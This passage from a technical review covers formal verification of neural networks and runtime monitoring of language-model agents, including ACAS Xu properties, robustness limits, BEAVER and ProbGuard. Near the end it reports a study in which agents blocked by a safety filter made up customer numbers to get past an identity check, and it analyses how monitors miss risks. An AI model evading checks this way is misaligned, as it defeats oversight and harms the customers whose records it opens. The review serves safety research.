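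Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, using an example from biology. Nobody knows what all of human DNA does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds compares the required knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. Developing only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

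Some supporters of the programme accept most of Dickson's specific points but still reach a different conclusion. They expect adversaries to become much more powerful within a decade, which would increase the need for proofs. They also expect AI to make it far easier to prove theorems, formalise requirements and produce verified software and hardware.

The prediction about theorem proving has held up well. Pan and colleagues cite recent AI proofs of major mathematical results. But a better prover helps only once there is a model to reason about. It could find the stop-sign proof faster, but it wouldn't reveal that the road is wet. Pan and colleagues' own results are more relevant to the dispute because their system also learned the model, though only for simple games.

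Starting from a range of states partly addresses Dickson's point about initial conditions, because the verifier then doesn't need exact data. The tools in the ARCH competition work this way. But the quadrotor and the balanced pole show that these ranges may have to be very small, even for simple systems with known equations.

Fulton and colleagues add that testing, the usual alternative to proof, would require an unrealistic amount of driving to show statistically that self-driving cars are safe. Even a slight modification would mean starting again. Test results also depend on the environment, since a million kilometres on dry roads provide little evidence about safety on ice.

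The critics' argument about missing rules is strongest where nobody can bound the model's error. An engineer can measure how badly brakes perform on a wet road, add a margin and prove that the car will stop under those conditions. There is no comparable measurement for the effects of an unfamiliar RNA molecule on the human body, so there is no obvious margin to add.

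## Correctness conditions that cannot be evaluated everywhere

The stop-sign proof in the previous section works because "before the sign" means x ≤ m, which a computer can check for any position. A verifier needs a test like this in every state its search reaches. Whether such a test exists depends largely on the system's inputs. Engineers can write one for a network that keeps aircraft apart, but not for a network that recognises pedestrians.

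### A rule for two aircraft

The ACAS Xu networks from the earlier sections are meant for unmanned aircraft. An early version of the system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 networks to replace the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

A network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

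Katz and colleagues, who introduced Reluplex, wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them covers every case in which

- the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away;
- it is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- it is flying almost exactly towards the first aircraft;
- the first aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

In all these cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A computer can check this for any input with a few comparisons. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks it applies to in just under eight hours total.

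Another of their properties failed on the one network they tested. The network's output for the counterexample differed from the original table, and the researchers said retraining would address it. A third property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn. The engineers could tell that the property was at fault because they knew how the networks were meant to behave.

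A property can also be true yet fall well short of what an operator wants. Under the conditions listed above, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof therefore doesn't show that the advice prevents a collision. That question also involves the motion of the aircraft, and Katz and colleagues left it for later work.

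### Local robustness as a substitute

Seshia and colleagues think it is hard to write a specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and perhaps impossible if the task amounts to a version of the Turing test. A formula for "this image shows a pedestrian" would have to cover people with umbrellas and people half hidden by parked cars, but exclude people on posters. Nobody has such a formula, or one for the open door in the lift example.

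Verifiers therefore check something else. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property and contrasts it with the rules over physical variables used for ACAS Xu. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, explain that local robustness remains well defined for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical or impossible. For a network f, an image x and a radius ε, the condition is

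f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

The distance is usually the largest change to any pixel. A proof of this condition is a guarantee against an attacker or a noisy sensor that changes each pixel by at most ε.

But a network can also be robust around an image that it gets wrong, as in the lift example. Verifiers can avoid this by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, but "correctly" then means matching a human label, which can be wrong. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) show a handwritten digit from the MNIST test set that is labelled 7 but fits a pattern they had verified for the digit 1, and they present it as evidence that the data are imperfect.

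The condition also covers only the neighbourhoods somebody chose. Geng and colleagues report that verifiable neighbourhoods of the MNIST training images contain 0% of the test images. In their example, a new handwritten 1 is further from its closest training image than an altered image that the network misclassifies as an 8. The verifiable radius around that training image must be small enough to exclude the altered image, so it also excludes the new 1.

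A larger radius covers more images but may include some that belong to a different class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this limit, they altered digits by hand so that people would read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human labellers on only 12% of these images, about the rate expected from guessing. It agreed on 60% of the images altered by a program.

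A limit of 0.4 is very loose. With a limit of 0.3, people changed their answer for only 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even training networks to be robust to changes below 0.1 made them more likely to ignore changes that matter.

This problem could also affect a pedestrian detector. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands 100 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The person fills about 17 by 5 pixels, or 85 in total. A robustness condition that allows any 100 pixels to change would therefore require the detector to give the same answer whether or not the person is there.

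Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the distance measure with an ideal one is as hard as solving the classification task. Under an ideal measure, two images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to any image of another class. With that measure and one labelled image of each class, a program could classify any new image by finding the closest labelled image.

The right measure also depends on the task. Wing notes that a network identifying cars on the road should ignore a dent in a car's side, but one doing quality control in a car factory should not.

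### Specifying the car instead of the network

Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need to specify the network at all, and should instead specify the whole system or a part of it that they can describe precisely. For example, a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. Engineers can state this condition, like the lift's rule about its door and motor, without referring to images.

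But a proof still needs a model of the camera, as it did for the lift. Suppose the model places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. To find out whether the car brakes, the verifier has to know which images the camera could deliver. A perfect environment model E would produce every possible picture of a pedestrian at 20 metres and no others. E would therefore need the formula that was missing from the property Φ, one that determines which pictures show a pedestrian at that distance.

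The move can still be worthwhile because the model only has to cover the roads where the car will drive, and engineers can compare its images with those from a real camera. They have no similar way to test a definition of "pedestrian" on its own.

The car may also have to check the distance while driving, and Seshia and colleagues note that the property then depends on a particular set of sensors. If the controller and the check use the same camera and network, they will miss the same pedestrians. A laser scanner would help because it measures the distance to an object without recognising it. But some rules depend on what the object is, such as giving way to a person waiting at a crossing but not to a lamp post.

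### Specifications from data and from other networks

Seshia and colleagues consider a "likely specification" good enough for testing the network itself. They suggest having programs infer one from examples, which is called specification mining.

Geng and colleagues do this with activation patterns. They run the network on all the training images of a digit and count how often each ReLU unit is on. With a threshold δ of 0.99, a unit on for at least 99% of the images must be on, a unit on for at most 1% must be off, and the others may be either. A verifier then tries to prove that every input matching this partial pattern gets the digit's label.

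The table adds up their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Threshold δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At 0.99, the share of images that follow their own digit's pattern ranges from 71% for eights to 84% for ones. The highest coverage Geng and colleagues report for a pattern they could verify is also 84%, compared with a baseline of 0%.

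Such a proof shows that the network gives the same answer to all inputs that follow the pattern, but not that the answer is right. Each of the 24 matches in the second row is an image labeled as one digit that follows the pattern of another. If a verifier finds such a proof for that pattern, either the network or the label is wrong, and a person has to look at the image to find out which.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) suggests that a pattern covering all the data from a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. But the pattern would define what the network treats as the class. If the training data included no people in wheelchairs, the pattern for "pedestrian" might well exclude them, and a proof that relies on the pattern could still succeed.

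Another approach is to put a second trained network into the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers a network f that drives a car and a network g that recognises stop signs. The property is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A computer can evaluate this property for every image, but the guarantee covers only the signs that g recognises. If g misses a sign covered in snow, the property holds for that image whatever the car does. The paper recommends training g on different data from f so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

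*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) connects the internal representations of an image classifier with those of a model trained on both images and text, so that engineers can state properties of the classifier in terms of concepts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts image generators into the specification to represent real-world changes. It acknowledges that the guarantee can be only as good as the network in the specification, which is also true of the other two methods.

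### Scores instead of yes or no

Goals in machine learning are usually expressed as costs or rewards, whereas most verifiers require a condition that is either true or false. Seshia and colleagues propose connecting the two with logics that return a number.

If a car must stay at least 2 metres from every object, a natural score at each moment is the distance to the nearest object minus 2. For a requirement that must always hold, the logic uses the lowest score of the drive, because an average would let a long safe stretch make up for a collision. A drive where the closest distance is 5 metres scores 3, and one where it is 1.5 metres scores −0.5.

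Scores make it easier to search for failures, because a program can move step by step towards drives with lower scores. They also show how much margin a design has. But calculating this score requires the distance, so the score is available only where a computer could already evaluate the yes-or-no condition. A score for "this image shows a pedestrian" would have to come from people or another network.

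The same problem affects a requirement such as "the network misses at most one pedestrian in a million". Counting the misses requires knowing which images contain pedestrians. If human labelers overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, their labels can't be used to verify a rate of one in a million.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Most verifiers read properties in the VNN-LIB language. Its first version could describe only one network with one input and one output, and different tools accepted different versions of the syntax. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar, number types and a precise meaning, and uses the theorem prover Agda to check that the definitions are consistent with one another. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format.

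A property can now refer to:

- several inputs and outputs, such as an image with accompanying data;
- values in the hidden layers of a network;
- several copies of the same network;
- two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one before and after quantisation;
- different networks that work together, such as f and g in the stop-sign example.

Copies let an engineer compare a network's answers to two inputs. Suppose a network sets a car's brakes according to the distance to an obstacle. The verifier can search for two distances where the network brakes harder at the longer one. If none exist, the engineer knows that a closer obstacle never leads to weaker braking, without having to specify the right braking force for any distance.

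Global robustness also compares two copies of the network. For any two inputs within δ of each other, not just those near labelled images, the outputs must differ by at most ε. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove this only for small networks, because two copies have twice as many ReLU units and the inputs can be anywhere. The condition has to compare scores rather than labels, since any classifier that uses more than one label must change its answer somewhere.

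The new version also lets an engineer declare that all numbers are real numbers. The verifier can then ignore rounding, and the declaration makes it explicit that the result may not hold for the network when it runs.

Each property is still a formula that uses "and" and "or" to join comparisons between sums and products of numbers from the networks. The formula can include "the image shows a pedestrian" only as the output of another network.

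Engineers can also make mistakes when translating a requirement into a formula. Given a VNN-LIB query, a verifier checks whether some input satisfies all the listed conditions. To prove that an output never exceeds 0.5, an engineer has to ask for an input where it does, and the requirement holds if none exists. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises having to negate requirements by hand.

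Scaling can also cause errors. If a program divides speeds by 100 before passing them to the network, a formula that limits the network's input to 30 allows speeds of up to 3,000. Alberti and colleagues' platform, CAISAR, lets engineers write properties in a higher-level language and translates them for nine verification tools. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a similar language in which engineers describe the problem itself rather than the network's raw inputs. Such tools make it less likely that someone verifies the wrong formula by accident, but they don't help when nobody has a formula for the correct behavior.

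### Networks written from a specification

When a complete specification exists, an AI system can sometimes write a network's weights directly. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model plain-language descriptions of tasks such as validating card numbers and detecting check in chess. For each task, the model used no training data and wrote a short Python program that set every weight of a small network.

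The researchers certified 12 of 15 such networks as exact on every input in a stated range. The largest, for chess, has about 195,000 weights. The card-number network has about 31,000, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. The researchers didn't have to try every string because the possible intermediate results reduce to 145 states. Certification took about a minute or less per network.

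The certificates also solve the problem of addition order described earlier. Most of the networks use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. If the absolute values in a sum, measured in the layer's smallest unit, add up to at most 2²⁴, every partial sum is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order. The earlier example, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, exceeds this limit, so its result could change.

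In a further test, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications, with a fresh session for each. The first attempt was exact for 25 of them. The other five networks calculated taxes and were within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar.

One of the original 15 networks calculates the day of the week. The model had written a constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by a day. The researchers could find and fix the error because a computer can work out the correct weekday for any date. The network is certified for the years 1600 to 2399. For dates outside that range, it still returns a weekday, with no sign that it might be wrong.

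An ordinary program can do what each of the 12 exact networks does, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the program is simpler for a rule on its own. A written network is useful where the hardware or the rest of the system requires a network. The method cannot be used to write a pedestrian detector, because nobody can give the model the rule that the detector would have to implement.

### The incompleteness theorem

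In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that AI verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, a string of a million random digits almost certainly has a much higher complexity than a string of a million zeros.

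Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x that contains the input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy. Let T be a formal theory that proves only true statements, that can express statements about P and K, and whose proofs a program can list one after another. The theorem is that for every sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

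P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that T proves such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. Write a program that lists T's proofs, stops at the first one that proves such a statement for a chosen n, and prints the x in it.
3. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, so its length is at most a constant plus a small multiple of log n.
4. For large n, this is shorter than n. The program outputs x, so K(x) is less than n.
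5. But T proved that K(x) is greater than n, and T proves only true statements, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is correct, but the contradiction comes entirely from the claim about K(x), and P could be any property. A verifier has to prove P(x) but never has to prove that x is complex, so Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity doesn't follow.

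Suppose the policy requires an even output, and the output is a random million-digit number ending in 4. T may be unable to prove that this number is complex, but it can prove from the last digit that the number is even. In general, if a program can always determine whether P(x) is true, a theory with basic arithmetic can prove P(x) for every compliant x by following the program's steps.

Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output. This can be sensible for other reasons, but if the conclusion were right, it would apply to these proofs too, because a proof that a fixed checker accepts is also a proof in a fixed formal system.

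Some verification problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. Bollig's lecture notes include such a result for recurrent networks in general, but it doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one. For ReLU networks and linear properties, Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic. A deployed computer has finite memory, so a verifier could in principle list all its states. Hasan's theorem therefore doesn't limit the verification of any particular deployed system.

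### What AI-written proofs change

The AI systems behind the mathematical proofs mentioned in the previous section can also greatly reduce the work of proof search in verification. But even with a good environment model, somebody has to supply the statement to be proved. A famous conjecture usually comes with a precise statement that experts have agreed on, but a pedestrian detector does not, and Wing points out that verification can go only as far as people can formalise what they want. An AI system could propose a definition of a pedestrian, such as an object between 1.2 and 2.2 metres tall that moves at less than 3 metres per second. It might then prove that the car brakes for every such object. A proof checker would accept the proof, although the definition leaves out small children and people who are running.

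Faster proofs can help engineers find such mistakes. An engineer could check whether the definition guarantees that the car brakes for a child one metre tall, and would find that it doesn't. In 2017, the search that found violations in 35 ACAS Xu networks and exposed a fault in the property took about 23 hours. Today's verifiers are fast enough on these networks for engineers to test many versions of a property in a day. They would still have to decide which cases to check and what the right answer is in each.

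## Language-model agents as probabilistic state graphs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model selects each action. The model writes an instruction such as "open this web page" or "pay this invoice", ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. The agent repeats this until it finishes the task. Its choices are partly random, so a verifier can describe it with a probabilistic state graph, like the Markov chain induced by a learned policy.

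A tool can compute this graph from the language model's own probabilities, which makes it exact but enormous. It can also estimate the graph from recordings of the agent at work. An estimated graph can be tiny, but it depends on which details of each situation an engineer chooses to keep.

### One state for every text

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token at random from that distribution. In the exact graph, a state is the text so far and each possible next token is a transition. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

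The graph of the lift stayed small because its paths kept returning to the same twelve states. Once two texts differ at some token, adding more tokens can't make them the same, so the graph of a language model is a tree that keeps branching. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of ten tokens.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds only the most likely part of the tree of possible outputs. At each step, its tool, LLMChecker, adds tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches α or it has k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a final state that represents everything it left out. A program then scores each text, for example on how positive it sounds, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

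The table shows a selection of the results. The texts were four or five tokens long, or ten for "Our story".

| Start of the text | Property | Model | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | leans male | Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 0.20% |
| The player won because | leans male | Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 0.03% |
| The player won because | leans male | Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 3.65% |
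| Lolita, light of my life, | closely matches the novel | Gemma 2B | 1,843 | 6% |
| Lolita, light of my life, | closely matches the novel | Gemma 7B | 1,823 | 33% |
| The exam was | clearly positive | Gemma 7B | 185 | 10% |
| The exam was | clearly positive | Llama 2 7B | 690 | 1% |
| Our story | always easy to read | Gemma 2B | 3,906 | 1.58% |

The Mistral graph took more than 13 hours to build and check, although it covered only five tokens after one short phrase. Each new phrase needs a new graph, even if the meaning hardly changes. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms, male-leaning text was much more probable with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

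### How much probability the graph holds

On 153 test prompts, the three most likely tokens had an average combined probability of about 90% in the Gemma models. If three tokens carried exactly 90% at every step, following all three each time would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences after ten steps, and the tool would have to run the network 29,524 times to find them. Those sequences would account for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total probability. After twenty steps, there would be 3.5 billion sequences accounting for 12%.

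Some steps also need many more tokens than the average. If three tokens were enough at each step after "The player won because", a graph for the next two tokens would have only 13 states. The graph for Gemma 2B had 9,637 states when the tool included as many tokens as it needed to reach 90% of the probability at each step.

For a property such as "the text leans male at some point", the computed probability is therefore a lower limit. In the Mistral test, α was 80%. If the tool kept exactly that share at each of the five steps, the graph held 33% of the probability, and the true value could be anywhere from the computed 3.65% to about 71%. The results, which Gross and colleagues call exact, are exact only for the shortened process, not for the language model itself.

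*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the missing probability by calculating lower and upper limits on the probability that a response satisfies a property. It always extends the most likely unfinished text, and a checking program decides whether each completed response satisfies the property. The lower limit is the total probability of the responses that passed, and the upper limit adds the probability of everything still undecided. If the 35% in the example above consisted of 30% that passed and 5% that failed, the true probability of passing would be between 30% and 95%.

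These limits are sound no matter when the tool stops, as are the ones SpaceScanner computes for networks. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that the tool's order of exploration settles every text above a chosen probability in the fewest possible runs of the network.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts meant to provoke bad responses. The table gives the results for toxic language in responses of up to 32 tokens. A prompt is "risky" if the tool proved that the probability of a toxic response is above 10%, and "safe" if it proved that the probability is at most 10%.

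| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average limits on non-toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 68% to 91% |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 57% to 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 0.4% to 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 3% to 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 2% to 24% |

Each prompt took about two minutes. A verifier that drew random responses and added up their probabilities proved only 34 prompts risky for the Llama model, because repeated responses added nothing to the total.

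The intervals are still wide, and longer responses make them wider. In these tests, the tool stopped following a response once its probability fell below 0.001. If the most likely token had a probability of 90% at every step, even the most likely text would fall below that cutoff after 66 tokens. The tool would leave every longer response undecided, unless the response had already broken the rule. An agent can write thousands of tokens during one task.

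Wadhwa and colleagues partly avoid this problem for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sample the long reasoning at random and compute limits only for the short answer that follows. In a test on computer code, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, they proved that the final answer still had a more than 10% chance of failing the check.

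A tree of tokens also covers only what the model writes. When an agent opens a web page, the page becomes part of the text, but the model's probabilities don't describe what the website will contain. Verifying the whole agent therefore also requires probabilities for its environment.

### Learning a small chain from recorded runs

Recordings of an agent show the combined effect of the model, its tools and its surroundings. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain from such recordings and use it to predict accidents. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method works as follows:

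1. Take the simple true-or-false statements from the safety property. Here they are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "it has been away for ten minutes".
2. Run the agent and record what happens.
3. Replace each recorded situation with the truth values of the statements. With three statements there are at most 2³ = 8 abstract states, and an expert removes impossible ones.
4. Count how often each abstract state follows each other one.
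5. Turn the counts into probabilities.
6. Check whether there is enough data for the required accuracy and confidence. If not, record more runs.

For step 5, the probability of moving from state i to state j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can possibly follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible move in the graph even if nobody has seen it happen. If the robot has left a state 30 times and three states could follow, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. This 3% comes entirely from the added 1, so the true probability could be one in a million.

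While the agent runs, a monitor works out the current abstract state and looks up the probability of staying safe from there. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the agent receives a warning that gives the rule, the current state and the risk.

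They tested the method on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

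The strictest monitor prevents most accidents, largely because it stops the agent from completing most of its tasks. Warnings look like a better compromise, though one run in seven is still unsafe with them.

The other test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Some traffic rules set a deadline. For example, the car must start within ten seconds when the light is green and the way is clear. Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state, so a missed deadline is a bad state the checker can look for.

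The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of those only a hundredth of a second. The longest warning at any threshold was 38.66 seconds, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

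### How many runs the bound needs

Step 6 gives the method its statistical guarantee. An engineer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. When the algorithm has enough data, the risk computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

Wang and colleagues calculate that, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks and between 185 and 1,016 for the driving scenarios. They recorded only 30 runs for each in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the monitors they tested. They acknowledge this and present the results as a test of practical usefulness.

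The lowest of these figures, 185, is the number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, requires to estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That margin of error is still large for a safety claim, since a computed risk of 5% could mean a true risk of 15%.

The other figures are higher mainly because small errors in the transition probabilities can greatly change the result. Suppose a car stays in the same abstract state with probability 0.9998 at each step, crashes with probability 0.0001 and gets clear with probability 0.0001. Its chance of eventually crashing is 1/2. If the crash probability per step is actually 0.0002, a difference of only 0.0001, the chance of eventually crashing is 2/3, about 17 percentage points higher.

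Apollo's chains are like this, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the added 1 for driving and use the plain frequencies, which need far less data. But they give any unrecorded move probability zero.

### Testing whether the chain has a memory

The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current abstract state, which is the Markov assumption. This is true by construction when the state contains the whole text, but may well be false when the state is only three true-or-false statements about a kitchen.

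*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a way to test it. The method, TraceToChain, groups the steps of recorded runs into states such as "plan", "call a tool" and "retry", and fits a chain that ends in success or failure. It accepts the chain only if two tests agree:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts.
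- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares the chain with a larger one in which the next step also depends on the previous state. It rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

On artificial data with known answers, the method accepted all 30 sets of runs from an ordinary Markov chain. For 15 sets from a chain whose next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none, while the AIC rejected all 15. A chain can therefore accurately predict how long success takes while misrepresenting what leads to it.

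In a further test, TraceToChain learned from half of the runs for each of seven simulated agent designs and predicted the other half. Its predicted chance of success within any given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. But these runs also came from true Markov chains, so the test shows only that the method can recover a chain when one exists. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges that this does not prove real agents behave like Markov chains, and leaves tests on real recordings to future work.

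Repeated attempts can also reveal differences that the single-attempt success rate does not show. If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed five times in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others, the probability is 50%. A large gap between the predicted and observed frequency of such streaks is therefore a sign that the chain leaves out something important.

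### Two histories in one state

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a company and must never send money to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. It gets the account number from the company's supplier list or from an email. It then opens the invoice, fills in the payment form and sends the payment.

If the number came from the list, the payment goes to a wrong account 1% of the time. If it came from an email, which may be fraudulent, this happens 30% of the time. In the recorded runs, 90% of the numbers came from the list. The abstract state "form filled in, not yet sent" covers both cases, so its recorded risk is

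0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 allows every payment, including those with a 30% risk, because the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.961. More recordings would make the 3.9% risk estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for every payment.

The tests in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* would probably miss this too. Both histories pass through "invoice open" and then "form filled in", so adding the previous state to the model makes no difference. They also take the same number of steps. A chain conditioned on the last three states would distinguish them, but with eight abstract states it could have up to 8³ = 512 combinations to estimate.

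A simpler repair is to add the statement "the account number came from an email". This at most doubles the number of abstract states, and the monitor would then stop the payments that have a 30% risk. But an engineer has to think of adding it, because ProbGuard takes its statements from the safety property, and a rule about whose account receives the money doesn't mention emails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of abstract states.

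### When tasks, tools and agents change

A learned chain describes the tasks in the recordings. If the company later takes on many new suppliers and half of the account numbers come from emails, the average risk rises from 3.9% to 15.5%, although the agent behaves as before. ProbGuard can sample tasks in realistic proportions if an engineer knows those proportions, but no statistical bound covers a later change in them.

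Websites and tools change as well, and some people will adapt to the agent. A fraudster who discovers that the agent accepts account numbers from emails will send more fraudulent emails. A Markov chain treats the share of fraudulent emails as a fixed probability, but that share depends on how the agent behaves. An engineer could model the fraudster's options as open choices in a Markov decision process and compute the worst case, but would have to list those options in advance.

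The monitor can also change the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without warnings, so the chain doesn't show how the agent responds to one, which could matter a great deal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a study of customer-service agents in which a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, they tried others, such as making up customer numbers to get past an identity check.

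This is a single study with two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its figures as very low. Still, it is a good reason to record new runs with the monitor switched on and to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions. The survey mentions another option, AgentGuard, which updates a Markov decision process and checks it while the agent runs. Such a system can follow gradual changes, but its estimates improve only after it has observed some of the new behaviour.

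### Rules, workflows and plans

Probabilistic models are rare in this field. Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only ProbGuard is based on one. A repeated search found eleven relevant papers that the survey had left out, including AgentGuard, so the true number is somewhat higher.

Many of the other methods avoid probabilities by checking what the agent is allowed to do. Some developers lay out an agent's work in advance as a graph of steps, and the program AgentProof can check this graph before the agent starts. Of 18 workflows it checked, 27% had structural faults and 55% broke a rule about human approval. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. The language model can behave unpredictably within a step, but the proof holds for every path through the graph. This doesn't help with agents that plan as they go, which Dantas and colleagues say is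 how most agents work in practice.

Model checkers can also examine a single plan after the language model writes it. The systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds. A third group of tools checks each action just before the agent carries it out. AgentSpec, for example, takes milliseconds per rule, but checking the next action can't show whether the whole plan will end well.

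All these methods need a formal rule, and language models often make mistakes when translating rules from ordinary language. In one test, GPT-4o wrote formal descriptions of planning problems that were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these percentages are probably out of date.

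### Typed actions and free text

Rules are easiest to evaluate when they concern actions with a fixed format. A payment command, for example, has separate fields for the account and the amount, and a command to delete a file contains the file's name. A verifier can therefore check, regardless of how the agent words its reasoning, that no payment exceeds $500 without approval, that the agent never deletes anything outside one folder, or that it confirms a customer's identity before it opens the customer's records.

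A field can have the right format and still contain a false value, like the customer numbers the agents made up. A program can catch these by looking up each number in a database. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that six didn't address this kind of check and the seventh addressed it only partly.

Free text is harder. The tools that compute token probabilities need a program that gives a verdict on each response, and their results are only as good as that program. Wadhwa and colleagues use a different one for each task:

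- For privacy, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a known leak.
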